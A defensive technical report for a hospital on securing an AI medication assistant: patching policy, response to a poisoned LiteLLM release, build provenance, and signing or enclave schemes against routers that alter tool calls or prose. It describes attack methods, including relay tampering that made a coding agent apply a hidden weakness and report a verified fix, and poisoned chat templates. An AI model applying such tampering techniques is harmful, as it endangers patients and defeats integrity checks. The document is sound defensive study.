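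The two risks are equal when the daily chance of exploitation is about 0.14%. The chance might be lower than that for a flaw in a component that no outsider can reach, and then the fix can wait too. The calculation is only a guide, because it treats both outcomes as equally bad and assumes that a week is enough to expose a poisoned release. Still, the difference between 1% and 30% is large enough that the conclusion holds even if the guesses are fairly bad, and attackers began using one LiteLLM flaw within days of its publication in April.

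*Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on October 14, 2026 that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. The poisoned release appeared a week later, on October 21. A hospital that made every update wait a week would have left the flaws open until then. One that always installed the newest version would have closed them promptly but then installed the malware. The hospital needs a rule that lets it install a named fix on October 14 and ignore an ordinary new release on October 21.

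This fast path needs its own checks, because an attacker who controls a project can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. An engineer should confirm that the flaw exists using a source the project doesn't control, and choose the oldest version that fixes it, since more people will have examined that version. The engineer should then review the changes and run the update in an isolated copy of the system, using fake credentials and recording every outgoing connection. These checks can fit into one working day. PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, so the hospital should set them to propose these updates but not install them.

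Sometimes the hospital can protect itself from the flaw before updating. For one LiteLLM vulnerability, the advisory reproduced on depscope.dev suggests blocking a single web address on the router until the upgrade is possible. A hospital that doesn't use the affected function can do this without disruption while it examines the fix.

### What to do after installing a poisoned update

Suppose the hospital's wrapper brought in LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the morning of October 21, and an engineer reads about it that afternoon. The server is running normally and patients are using the assistant.

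The engineer first isolates the server by cutting its network connections, but leaves it switched on because shutting it down would erase its memory. The portal shows patients the pharmacy's telephone number instead of the assistant. Any other machine that installed the package needs to be isolated too, including developers' laptops and the build pipeline. Searching only for programs that use LiteLLM could miss affected machines, because the compromised version ran whenever Python started. It also fetched new code every hour, so each hour of delay gave the attacker another chance to install something else.

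Next, responders copy the memory, disk, installation records and network logs to a separate machine. Once the affected machine is offline, it is better to preserve this evidence before deleting the malicious file, because the file and its timestamps help show when the malware first ran and what it could read. LiteLLM's advice in March listed the deletion first.

A second person should start replacing credentials straight away, without waiting for the copying to finish, because attackers can use stolen cloud keys within hours. Credentials that reach patient records or cloud accounts should come first. The replacements have to cover every secret the server could read, whether or not the assistant used it: the provider's API key, database passwords, each plugin's credentials, patients' login tokens and any keys that engineers left on the machine. PyPI's advisory, circulated by Schaumann (2026)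 in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, likewise recommends assuming that all credentials available to LiteLLM may have leaked.

Two of the failures behind these attacks happened at this stage. Aqua Security replaced its credentials while the attackers may still have been able to read the new ones, so the hospital should create replacements on a clean machine and never copy them to the infected one. LiteLLM knew in May that its master key had leaked, but nobody revoked it. For each credential, a named person should revoke the old value, try it, and record that it no longer works.

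The engineers then rebuild the server from scratch, using the last lock file from before the poisoned update. Deleting the package wouldn't undo any other changes the attacker may have made to the machine. The old versions need checking too. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and published a hash for each so users could check their copies. The hospital reruns its end-to-end test before reconnecting the new server.

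The hospital also has to consider whether the attack affected patients. The known malware stole credentials, and nobody has reported that it changed a model's answers. But its backdoor could run any code the attacker supplied, and the server reads every question and submits every refill, so the hospital can't rule out tampering. The period to review starts when the server installed the update and ends when the last stolen credential stopped working, which may be well after the server went offline.

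A pharmacist compares every refill draft from that period with the patient's prescription in the pharmacy system's own records. Engineers should rely on logs stored on other machines to review the conversations. A program can rebuild each prompt with the approved wrapper and flag any logged prompt that differs from the rebuilt version. Clinicians then read the answers about high-risk drugs and the answers to flagged prompts first. If the log shows that the assistant told a patient on warfarin that she could take ibuprofen, someone should phone her that day, without waiting to find out whether the malware or the model caused the error.

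## Checking where components came from

When the hospital rebuilds a server from an old lock file, the hashes show that each package is the same one as before, but not who made it, from what source code or by what process. The hospital needs verifiable evidence of those facts, which is called provenance. Several frameworks supply it for packages and, less often, for models.

### What each framework records

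Much of this evidence uses a common format, the in-toto statement. The statement lists the files it describes, each with its hash, then gives the type of claim and the claim itself, for example that a particular build service compiled the file from a particular commit. The signature covers the whole statement, so nobody can attach the claim to a different file without invalidating the signature. *A Difference Without a Distinction*, a 2026 study of package registries, notes that the in-toto framework also includes layouts, which name who may perform each step of a process.

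A build attestation is a signed statement of how a software package was built and from what source. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry specification for what such a statement should contain and how far to trust it. The current version, 1.2, has one track for builds and one for source code. The levels below come from SLSA's *Build: Track Basics* and *Source*.

| Level | Main requirement | What the user gains |
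|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of the build | Protection against mistakes, though anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Protection against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | Builds can't influence one another, and build steps can't reach the signing secrets | Protection against tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | Version control | An exact name for each version of the code |
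| Source L2 | A complete history and a record of who changed what | Changes that an investigator can trace to an account |
| Source L3 | The source platform enforces the project's own rules | Evidence that nobody skipped those rules |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Protection against a single malicious insider |

A package's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies, which may have no provenance. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, tracks for dependencies and for the build environment are still drafts.

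Developers who signed software used to have to guard a secret key for years and find a way to give users the matching public key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the signing system Sigstore removes both tasks. The build service proves its identity with a token, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the file and records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Users check the certificate and the log instead of collecting keys. Maintainers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

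The Python registry PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024, when it also announced an interface that installers can use to check them (PyPI, 2024). These attestations build on trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from a named workflow instead of from anyone with a permanent token. EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026) notes that npm, crates.io and RubyGems have also adopted trusted publishing. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a package's provenance typically shows the repository, commit and workflow behind it, along with the date of the log entry.

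The Open Source Security Foundation has a separate signing format for models, OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025) that one signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a bundle, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads). The signer can use a company certificate, a plain key or Sigstore. To verify a Sigstore signature, an engineer gives the checking program the model, the signature file and the expected signer's identity.

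A developer's signature on a model doesn't match a copy that a volunteer has compressed, because compression changes the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". A hospital can close it by verifying the original model and then doing the compression itself.

A software bill of materials can list the packages in the hospital's inventory. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and CycloneDX also has a version for machine learning. The hospital can use the list to find every server that contains LiteLLM 1.107.0, for example, but the list can be inaccurate, so an engineer has to compare it with what is installed. The SLSA specification compares a bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and SLSA itself to the safety rules that make the label credible.

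C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a photo, video or other media file, showing which tool made the file and how people edited it. It was not designed for prompts or tool calls. Programs create, forward and discard a tool call within seconds, and nothing on the hospital's path checks for a C2PA record or rejects a message without one. Even a valid record would do little to show whether the pharmacy system should act on the call. That system has to confirm that a refill draft belongs to this patient, that it isn't a repeat of yesterday's, and that nobody changed 2.5 mg to 5 mg on the way.

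### Verifying one package

SLSA's *Build: Verifying artifacts* warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". To inspect it, the installer needs a policy that specifies which signer, source and build process the hospital expects, because a valid signature alone could come from an attacker.

Suppose the hospital's wrapper uses an invented package called doseformat, and version 3.2 has just appeared with an attestation. Before installing it, a program makes five checks:

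| Check | What the evidence shows | What the policy requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package hash | The statement lists one hash | The downloaded file has that hash | Pass |
| Signature | A Sigstore certificate and a log entry | Both are valid, and the certificate belongs to the project's release workflow | Pass |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service | The builder is on the hospital's list, trusted up to Build L2 | Pass |
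| Source commit | The right repository, but a commit on a branch called "trial" | A commit on the repository's main branch | Fail |
| Build settings | One setting that the policy doesn't mention | Only known settings with approved values | Fail |

The installer stops, whereas a program that made only the first two checks would have installed the package. A developer may have released an unfinished version by mistake, or an intruder may have run the real workflow on their own code. An engineer can ask the project's maintainers what happened while the old version keeps running.

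Ready-made tools can do much of this. The Janssen Project's *SLSA Verification*, for example, gives users commands that take the file, its provenance, and the expected repository and release tag. The hospital still has to choose those expected values and set its installer to reject a package when the command reports an error.

SLSA's guidance describes three ways to choose the expected values. The producer can publish them, the source repository can define them, or the user can record the values from the first version and raise an alert when a later one differs. The last option, called trust on first use, probably suits a hospital best because it works without the producer's help. However, the first version might already be the attacker's. An engineer can reduce that risk by starting from the supplier's own website, as when checking a plugin's publisher. The policy should also treat a missing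 attestation as a difference, since an attacker with a stolen upload token may leave it out.

The file of expected values needs the same protection as the list of approved prompt hashes.

### Malicious packages with truthful attestations

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for building web applications such as patient portals. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker published them all within about six minutes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that one of the packages has over 12.7 million downloads a week. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys, and they carried valid attestations.

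The attacker didn't need to steal anyone's password or forge a signature:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any outsider can. One of the project's workflows ran the proposed code automatically, with access to a cache that other builds shared.
2. The code placed poisoned files in the cache, where they lay for eight hours.
3. A maintainer then made an ordinary change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned files, and these took the short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

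The attestations correctly recorded that GitHub's hosted build service had run TanStack's release workflow on the main branch of TanStack's repository. They did not cover whether the packages contained only what TanStack's developers had written, though anyone who saw a valid attestation could easily have assumed they did. The policy for doseformat would not have caught the problem, because the builder, repository, branch and workflow were all as expected.

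Unit 42 calls this the first worm to publish malicious npm packages with valid Build L3 provenance, and the SANS Internet Storm Center also gives the level as L3. In a post about the attack, SLSA (2026) replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but the text of the standard supports its claim. L3 requires that one build cannot poison another's cache and that build steps cannot reach the signing secrets, yet the attacker poisoned a cache and reached the secrets. A hospital should therefore read how builders isolate builds and assign levels itself, rather than accept the level a supplier advertises.

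GitHub users can reach L3 by running their builds through a shared workflow that individual developers don't control. That makes an attack like this one harder, but whoever controls the workflow must be trustworthy. L3 also depends on the integrity of the build platform, so it doesn't protect against a malicious insider who runs it.

Other evidence could have exposed the TanStack packages. Both workflow runs failed because of failing tests, yet packages appeared on npm during the runs. According to SLSA, an alert for this combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check for it. Each package also contained a 2.3 MB file that was missing from the package's file list. Anyone who independently built the packages from TanStack's source, without the poisoned cache, would have produced files that differed from the published ones.

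On May 29, malware in an editor extension compromised a GitHub account at Red Hat, and an attacker used the account to push unauthorised code, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Thirty-two malicious packages reached npm. Unit 42 reports that these also carried valid provenance, and that it was accurate because Red Hat's pipeline had built them. The malicious code was in the commits, so an independent rebuild from those commits would have reproduced the malware.

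The weak point at Red Hat was code review, which the attacker bypassed. A policy requiring signed evidence of a second person's approval should have rejected the packages. Unit 42 also describes the commits as orphans, meaning they had no connection to the project's history, so a strict check of the source branch might have been enough to block the packages. Red Hat found no affected products and said customers had no reason to download these packages directly.

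### Six cases

The same frameworks perform very differently depending on where the attacker gets in. "Prevented" in the table applies only if the hospital checks the evidence and refuses anything that fails.

| Case | Prevented | Made traceable | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release uploaded with a stolen token (LiteLLM, March 2026) | Yes, by a policy that requires an attestation from the project's own workflow | A bill of materials shows which servers have the bad version | Everything, if the project has never published attestations |
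| Malicious maintainer (xz Utils) | Only if Source L4 applies and the second reviewer spots the code | Source records show who wrote and approved the change | Build attestations and signatures all look normal |
| Compromised build process (SolarWinds, TanStack) | Build L3 stops attacks from other builds; an independent rebuild reveals altered files | The attestation leads investigators to the workflow | L2 attestations look normal; L3 doesn't cover a corrupt build platform |
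| Altered chat template | Yes, by a model signature that covers the template and comes from the original developer | An AI bill of materials can record the template's hash | A signature on the weights alone |
| Unauthorised prompt change (Grok, May 2025) | Yes, by Source L4 and a service that loads only approved versions | Source L2 records who changed the text and when | Edits outside the repository; text that the provider adds |
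| Dishonest router | No | No | The operator can run genuine, signed software and still alter messages |

When LiteLLM was attacked in March, a hospital using trust on first use would have had no earlier attestation to compare with the bad release because, according to PyPI, the project adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Brett Cannon (2026), a Python developer, argued that attestations and pylock.toml, a lock file format that can include them, would have helped against the attack, which is right for a project that already publishes attestations.

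Trusted publishing removes the permanent token that the March attackers stole, but an attacker can still publish malicious packages with a compromised developer account, as happened at Red Hat. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, wrongly claims that trusted publishing makes this impossible and eliminates this kind of attack.

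A signature protects a chat template only if it covers the template file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. People often edit templates after signing, so an attacker's changes go unnoticed. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but model hubs rarely do this. The policy also has to name the original developer, since a volunteer who alters a template can sign the altered bundle with a valid key.

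Although a prompt isn't a package, the hospital can keep it in a repository that meets Source L4. The repository's platform then records that two people approved each version, and the assistant's server loads only versions with that record. This gives an outside auditor better evidence than the hospital's word that it follows its change procedure. The review would also cover the old instructions that an update brought back in Grok's July failure, if they were in the same repository. The two reviewers would still have had to notice them.

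None of these frameworks addresses a dishonest router, because they describe stored files. The hospital could verify every package in its own router software and still know nothing about the copy an outside operator runs, or about what that operator does to a message.

### How much software carries this evidence

Attestations have spread quickly on PyPI but are still the exception. At the launch in November 2024, just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects published them, according to Sigstore. PyPI's review of the year (2025) reported that 17% of all uploads in 2025 included one, and that more than 20% came through trusted publishing, which over 50,000 projects used. With more than 3.9 million new files that year, 17% is roughly 660,000 attested files. These figures count uploads, so they don't show what share of a particular hospital's packages has attestations, or how many users check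 them.

Model signing is mostly limited to a few large catalogues. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the model-signing specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. A hospital that downloads a compressed model from a volunteer probably won't find the developer's signature.

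The hospital can't reject every component that lacks provenance, because little of its software would be left. It can require an attestation wherever a project normally publishes one, and keep a written list of exceptions. For packages on that list, it relies on its lock file, its own reviewed copies and the waiting period for new releases.

For a few critical packages without attestations, such as the library that handles tool calls, the hospital can build them itself from the tagged source, sign its own statement about each build, and let the application server accept only those builds. This takes an engineer's time at every update, and it doesn't remove malicious code that is already in the source. But it would have kept out the March LiteLLM releases, which had no counterpart on GitHub.

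Checking the provenance of several dozen indirect packages is also a lot of work. SLSA lets a trusted verifier examine the evidence and publish one signed summary, which users can check instead. The hospital then depends on the verifier's judgement, so it should ask which checks the summary covers.

The hospital can start most easily with the software it writes itself. It already knows the right repository, workflow and reviewers for its wrapper and prompts, so it can write an exact policy and enforce it without waiting for any supplier.

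### Evidence of origin is not evidence of safety

Critics of provenance point to the TanStack and Red Hat attacks. The malicious packages had accurate attestations, which did not protect the people who installed them and may have made the packages look more trustworthy. The SANS Internet Storm Center concludes that having provenance no longer means a package isn't malicious. Strictly speaking, it never did, since the SLSA specification excludes code quality and producers who intend harm. For closed-source products, it offers no remedy against a malicious producer. A hospital that buys a closed plugin can learn from an attestation that the vendor built it, but not what it does.

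The argument for provenance is that it connects the package on the server to its source code. Most other checks examine only the source code or a test copy. An engineer's review of the wrapper's code on GitHub helps patients only if the package on the server came from that code. Mozilla.ai makes the same point about the March attack on LiteLLM. Provenance also lets a hospital concentrate its trust in a few build services that experts can examine closely, instead of in every developer who has permission to upload a package.

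Unit 42 concludes that checking provenance is necessary but no longer sufficient, which seems right. Missing or unexpected provenance is a good reason to reject a package, but a package with valid provenance still needs every other check. A new version of doseformat that passes all five checks should still go through the waiting period and a run in the isolated copy of the system. If it tries to contact an unfamiliar address during that run, the engineer should reject it.

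## Verifying that messages were not altered on the way

Provenance checks examine stored files, so they can't detect whether a router's operator is running genuine, signed software but changing a dose from 2.5 mg to 5 mg in a tool call. To detect that change, the hospital needs evidence about each message.

### What one changed field can do

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's response into prose that a person reads and fields that software acts on, such as tool calls.

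To measure what a relay could do by changing those fields, the researchers ran a popular open-source relay on their own machines. After the model answered, the relay changed one field so that a correct bug fix also contained a security weakness. In one trial, one altered line made a website display visitors' text without first disabling any code hidden in it. Claude Code applied the line, every test passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

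The main experiment used bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. Of 18 bugs, 12 were suitable, and running five models on each gave 60 runs. Public tests checked whether the fix worked, and a hidden check tested for the weakness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

| Task | Passed the public tests | Failed the hidden security check |
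|---|---|---|
| Django, response unaltered | 58.1% | 10.5% |
| Django, response altered | 51.7% | 69.0% |
| APPS, response unaltered | 65.4% | 0% |
| APPS, response altered | 62.4% | 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests |

The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed. That can't be right, because only 51.7% of the altered Django runs passed them. The share of runs that contained the weakness and also passed must be between about 20% and 50%. The APPS figure is easier to interpret because it counts only solutions that had passed, and nearly all of them contained the weakness.

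Detectors that looked for suspicious content missed most of the altered responses. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best one caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the Django ones. A hospital would face the same difficulty, since nothing about a 5 mg warfarin tablet looks suspicious. On a benchmark of agent tasks in ten non-coding roles, changing a field redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases.

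The five models date from the first half of 2026, but a newer one would probably have done no better, because the relay made its change after the model had finished. The exact rates matter less, because they come from single runs and the researchers chose both the weaknesses and the hidden checks.

### Signing the fields that cause actions

The provider can sign the tool call before the router receives it, and the hospital's server can check the signature before executing the call. But honest routers often rearrange a response or change its spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the exact characters. A dishonest router can also delete the signature, which works if the server accepts unsigned calls.

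Luo and colleagues designed a scheme called sign-c to deal with both problems. It adds a gateway next to the model and a small checking program, the shim, next to the agent. Both convert a response into a canonical form, a standard version that comes out the same however a router has arranged the original. It keeps the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The gateway then signs four values:

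b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s identifies the session and t the turn within it, q is the request, c is the part of the response that causes actions, κ converts q and c to canonical form, and H is a hash. The shim computes the same four values from what it sent and received. It releases the tool call only if the values match and the signature is valid.

Pinning prevents a router from deleting the signature undetected. The shim stores the provider's public key and a rule that responses on this route always carry a signature, so it rejects any response without one. The hospital has to get the key and the rule by a path the router can't influence, such as a direct connection to the provider's website or a signed installer. The router can still block messages, but the hospital would soon notice.

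In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 honest ones. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.4%, which at 1,000 refills a day could mean about four rejected by mistake each day. The honest reformatting in the tests was limited to reordering fields and changing spacing. Real routers also reassemble streamed answers and translate between two providers' formats, which the tests did not cover.

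The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took. For a one-second reply, the share would be about 0.3%, still negligible. No provider took part in the study, so the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves. They suggest a provider could put the signature in a single response header and publish its key on its own website.

### One refill draft on its way through the router

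Suppose the patient on warfarin asks for a refill, and the provider signs a tool call for 2.5 mg tablets. The simplified table shows what the hospital's shim would do in six situations.

| What the router does | Tool call that arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the call unchanged | `{"tool":"draft_refill","drug":"warfarin","mg":2.5}` | Accepted |
| Reorders the fields and adds spaces | `{ "mg": 2.5, "drug": "warfarin", "tool": "draft_refill" }` | Accepted, because the canonical form is the same |
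| Changes the dose | `{"tool":"draft_refill","drug":"warfarin","mg":5}` | Rejected, because the hash of the call differs |
| Changes the dose and deletes the signature | `{"tool":"draft_refill","drug":"warfarin","mg":5}` | Rejected, because the pinned rule requires a signature |
| Sends yesterday's signed call again | `{"tool":"draft_refill","drug":"warfarin","mg":2.5}` | Rejected, because the session and turn don't match |
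| Alters the request before the model reads it | `{"tool":"draft_refill","drug":"warfarin","mg":2.5}` | Rejected, if the canonical form covers the altered part |

The pharmacy system's rule would also reject the 5 mg draft, since it doesn't match her prescription, but the rule can't distinguish a tampered message from a model's mistake. A failed signature check shows that something changed the message between the provider and the hospital's server, so the hospital knows whom to investigate. Signatures are more useful for actions that no existing record can confirm, such as a bank customer's first payment to a new recipient.

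### A genuine answer to an altered question

The provider's signature has to cover the request as well as the response. If a router deletes warfarin from a patient's drug list before the request reaches the model, the model may reply that ibuprofen is usually fine, and the provider will sign that reply. A signature that covered only the response could be worse than none, because it would give the hospital a reason to trust advice that is dangerous for a patient on warfarin.

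The request is one of the four values in sign-c, but Luo and colleagues define the canonical form in terms of tool calls and the reason for stopping, so it is unclear how much of a request's ordinary text the hash protects. A hospital would need to confirm that the hash covers the system prompt and the drug list.

A bigger gap is that sign-c deliberately leaves the text of the answer unsigned, because signing it made the shim reject legitimate responses that a router had only reformatted. A router could therefore change "do not take ibuprofen" to "you can take ibuprofen" without invalidating any signature. The scheme's optional encryption of the whole message should also prevent this, since the router would see only encrypted text, but the researchers still list unauthenticated prose among its limitations.

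Guan (2026) proposes AEX, a protocol for existing model APIs that covers the prose in a model's responses. The provider attaches a signed statement to each response that ties the hash of the request to the hash of the complete answer. The client chooses whether the request hash covers the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. In the last case, the hash also records which of the named fields were absent, so a router can't add one that the client left out without being detected. The client can also mark the statement as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

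AEX can also record changes that the hospital has agreed to. For example, if a contractor removes patients' names from requests before the provider receives them, the contractor signs a receipt containing the hash of each request before and after the change. If several companies make changes, their receipts must form an unbroken chain from the request the hospital sent to the one the provider answered. Similar receipts can cover changes to the answer, such as filtering.

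A receipt identifies who made a change, but it doesn't show that the change was sensible. If the contractor's software removed "warfarin" along with the patient's name, its receipt would still be valid. Someone still has to compare the text before and after the change, at least for a sample of messages.

Long answers raise a further problem because providers usually stream them in pieces. "You can take ibuprofen", followed by "only if you are not taking warfarin", becomes dangerous if someone cuts off the second piece. AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes. Leaving out some technical labels, the calculation is:

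- h₀ = H(hash of the request)
- hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, hash of piece i)

The provider signs the last value. Changing, dropping or reordering any piece changes that value, and a stream that ends without the final signature counts as cut short. The portal should therefore wait for that signature before it displays medical advice, although patients would no longer see the answer appear gradually.

The signed statements need the same protection as the medical record, because someone who obtained a log of hashes could hash likely questions until one matched. Guan recommends adding a random number to each request, but the example format includes that number in the signed statement, so the number wouldn't stop anyone who had the complete log.

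Guan built a prototype that passed all 60 of its automated tests and checked a message in about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype shows that the design can be built, but it ran on one machine with a simulator in place of a model, so it provides little evidence of how commercial routers would handle the design.

### Running the router inside an enclave

Both signing schemes depend on the provider. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS as a remedy that a router's operator could introduce alone. The part that handles plain text runs in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the ordinary machine, which never receives the plain text.

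The hospital has to know that the right program is running in the enclave before it sends anything. It finds out through remote attestation, signed hardware evidence of which program is running there:

1. The operator publishes the source code. An engineer at the hospital, or someone the hospital trusts, reads it, builds it, and records a hash of the result.
2. At the start of a session, the hospital's client sends the enclave a random number.
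3. The hardware returns a signed document containing the hash of the running program, the random number, and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
4. The client compares all three with what it expects and sends the patient's message only if they match.
5. The enclave forwards the message, unchanged, to a provider address built into the program.

The random number stops the operator from presenting an old document. The certificate stops the operator from showing evidence about a genuine enclave while receiving the connection elsewhere. The provider addresses are part of the program, so the operator can't divert messages to a cheaper reseller without changing the hash.

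The order of these steps matters. Some existing enclave gateways let clients check the evidence only after sending the message, when a dishonest operator may already have read it.

The code that handles plain text has 851 lines, few enough for one engineer to read carefully. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in copies of it and asked two coding agents to review them. Claude Code found all ten, and Codex found eight. A hospital could use such a review as a second opinion. But the test used only ten faults, all written by the researchers, so it doesn't establish how well an agent would do against a skilled attacker.

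For a small request, the router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounts for 2 milliseconds. A 4 MB file, such as a scanned letter, added 183 milliseconds. Opening a session adds a one-time delay of 12 milliseconds. These delays would not bother a patient who is already waiting a second or more for the model.

### Enclave side channels and other things to trust

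The operator cannot read an enclave's memory, but the enclave's activity can still reveal information through physical effects called side channels, such as the time an operation takes or the order in which a program uses memory. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves this way, and the router's operator has the machine in its own building. Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure and leave these attacks out of scope, so AEGIS offers no protection if that assumption is wrong.

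The operator can also learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, without attacking the enclave. A streamed answer reveals roughly how long each word fragment is, and researchers have previously reconstructed text from such lengths. A router's operator is unusually well placed to do this because it sees every connection. Padding the pieces to a standard size would hide their lengths, but AEGIS doesn't do that yet. For sensitive subjects, asking for each answer in one block would be a reasonable precaution.

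| | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tool call | Client rejects it | Client rejects it | Router's operator cannot make the change |
| Altered prose | Not covered by the signature | Client rejects it | Router's operator cannot make the change |
| Altered request | Rejected, for the parts the canonical form keeps | Rejected, for the parts the client chose | Router's operator cannot make the change |
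| Secrecy from the router | Only with the optional encryption | No | Yes, apart from size and timing |
| Whose cooperation it needs | The provider | The provider, and anyone allowed to change messages | The router's operator |
| What the hospital must trust | The provider's key and the shim | Every signer's key | The processor, the 851 lines and the public certificate system |

None of the three covers changes made before the hospital's server prepares the message for sending. If a browser extension adds a paragraph, or the wrapper drops warfarin from the drug list, the server will hash or encrypt the altered text and every later check will pass. The hospital has to catch these changes by comparing the message with the approved prompt.

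The choice between signatures and an enclave depends partly on what the hospital fears most. An enclave protects against a router that copies patients' questions, which signatures do not. But it protects only the router that runs in it, while a provider's signature still works if the message passes through other routers on the way back. The two approaches can also be combined, and Guan suggests that an enclave could issue the signed statements.

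Organisations that powerful adversaries might target should be more sceptical of attestation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and judged none adequate when a state with advanced capabilities runs the deployment. A national tax agency using a foreign router would have to take the possibility of state control seriously, while a local hospital probably has more urgent risks to address.

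### Whether any major provider signs its tool calls

As of early December 2026, no major provider appears to sign tool calls in a way that customers can verify. Luo and colleagues report that providers attach no integrity data that a client could check. In March, the blogger meawoppl (2026) argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had the means to sign their outputs but had not done so. In August, Flores (2026) proposed an internet standard for signed responses in *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, a one-person draft that no standards body has adopted. In November, Wu and colleagues still described signed responses as needing a provider's support.

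This suggests that the feature does not exist yet, though a provider could announce it at any time. The hospital should ask its own provider and describe the feature precisely, because several existing features have similar names.

Anthropic's API, for example, returns the model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" with a field called "signature". When the client passes the blocks back to the API, the provider uses this field to verify that Claude generated them, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. The cryptographer Matthew Green concluded in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that Anthropic's field doesn't seem to contain a true signature. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks appear to be encrypted text with a built-in tamper check that requires the provider's secret key, so the hospital can't check them itself.

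Green could also reuse an unmodified block from one account in another, so a valid block may come from a different conversation.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar feature for Gemini, which is even easier to misread because the signature is attached to the tool call itself. The signature preserves the model's reasoning between steps. The client can't read it and must return it exactly as received. When the model requests several tools at once, only the first call has a signature.

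Even a perfect check by the provider would come too late for the warfarin patient, because the provider sees the block again only with the next request, after the hospital's server has executed the altered call. The router also handles that request, so it could change 5 mg back to 2.5 mg before the provider checks it.

Anthropic has introduced a stricter check for some accounts. Its API returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or the messages before an earlier thinking block have changed. The check could catch a router that edits a conversation inconsistently, but it seems unlikely to catch one that makes the same edit every time, because the provider never receives the original.

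Routers can sign messages too. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes a feature that signs each tool call the router sends to an MCP server. The server can then refuse calls that bypassed the router, which is useful for access control. But a router operator who changed the dose would sign the changed call, so the signature is not evidence of what the model wrote.

Phala, a smaller service based on enclaves, comes closer to what the hospital needs. Its gateway issues signed receipts that customers can check, and each receipt covers the exact request and response. According to its documentation, a receipt by itself is just the gateway's assertion. The customer also has to examine the evidence about the model provider behind the gateway, and the quality of that evidence varies.

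The large providers may have held back on sign-c because few customers have asked for it. Cost doesn't explain the delay, since sign-c needs one key pair per provider and one signature per response. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues that any workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. A single hospital has little influence over a provider's plans, but a national health service or a group of banks could make signed tool calls a condition of purchase.

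A provider's signature doesn't prove to customers which model answered, because the signature would still be valid if the provider named the wrong model.

### Protecting messages before providers sign them

A direct connection is still the best choice for a single assistant, because ordinary encryption then protects everything sent between the hospital's server and the provider, including prose, without any new software.

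A hospital that needs a router can sometimes check the messages it relays against the provider's records. *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that the API can store a response and return it later, though only to the project that made the original request. If the router uses the hospital's own account, the server could fetch the stored response over a direct connection and check that the tool call matches before executing it. Where the provider also stores the request, the hospital should compare it with the one it sent.

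That step takes time, so it is better used on high-risk actions and random samples than on every message. It also requires the provider to keep patients' conversations for a while, which the hospital's privacy rules may forbid.

If neither option works, the hospital can look for a router that runs in an enclave and lets the client verify it before sending anything. The supplier should publish the router's source code so that an outsider can build it and check that its hash matches the attested one. If the supplier offers attestation but no source code, the hospital has to trust code that nobody outside the company has read.

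The hospital controls both ends of the connection between its application server and the pharmacy system, so it can sign those messages today without anyone else's permission, using the existing internet standard for signing web messages. The signature protects a refill draft from changes by any integration software in between, provided that software doesn't have to rewrite the signed parts. Signing doesn't correct a draft that was already wrong when the application server signed it.

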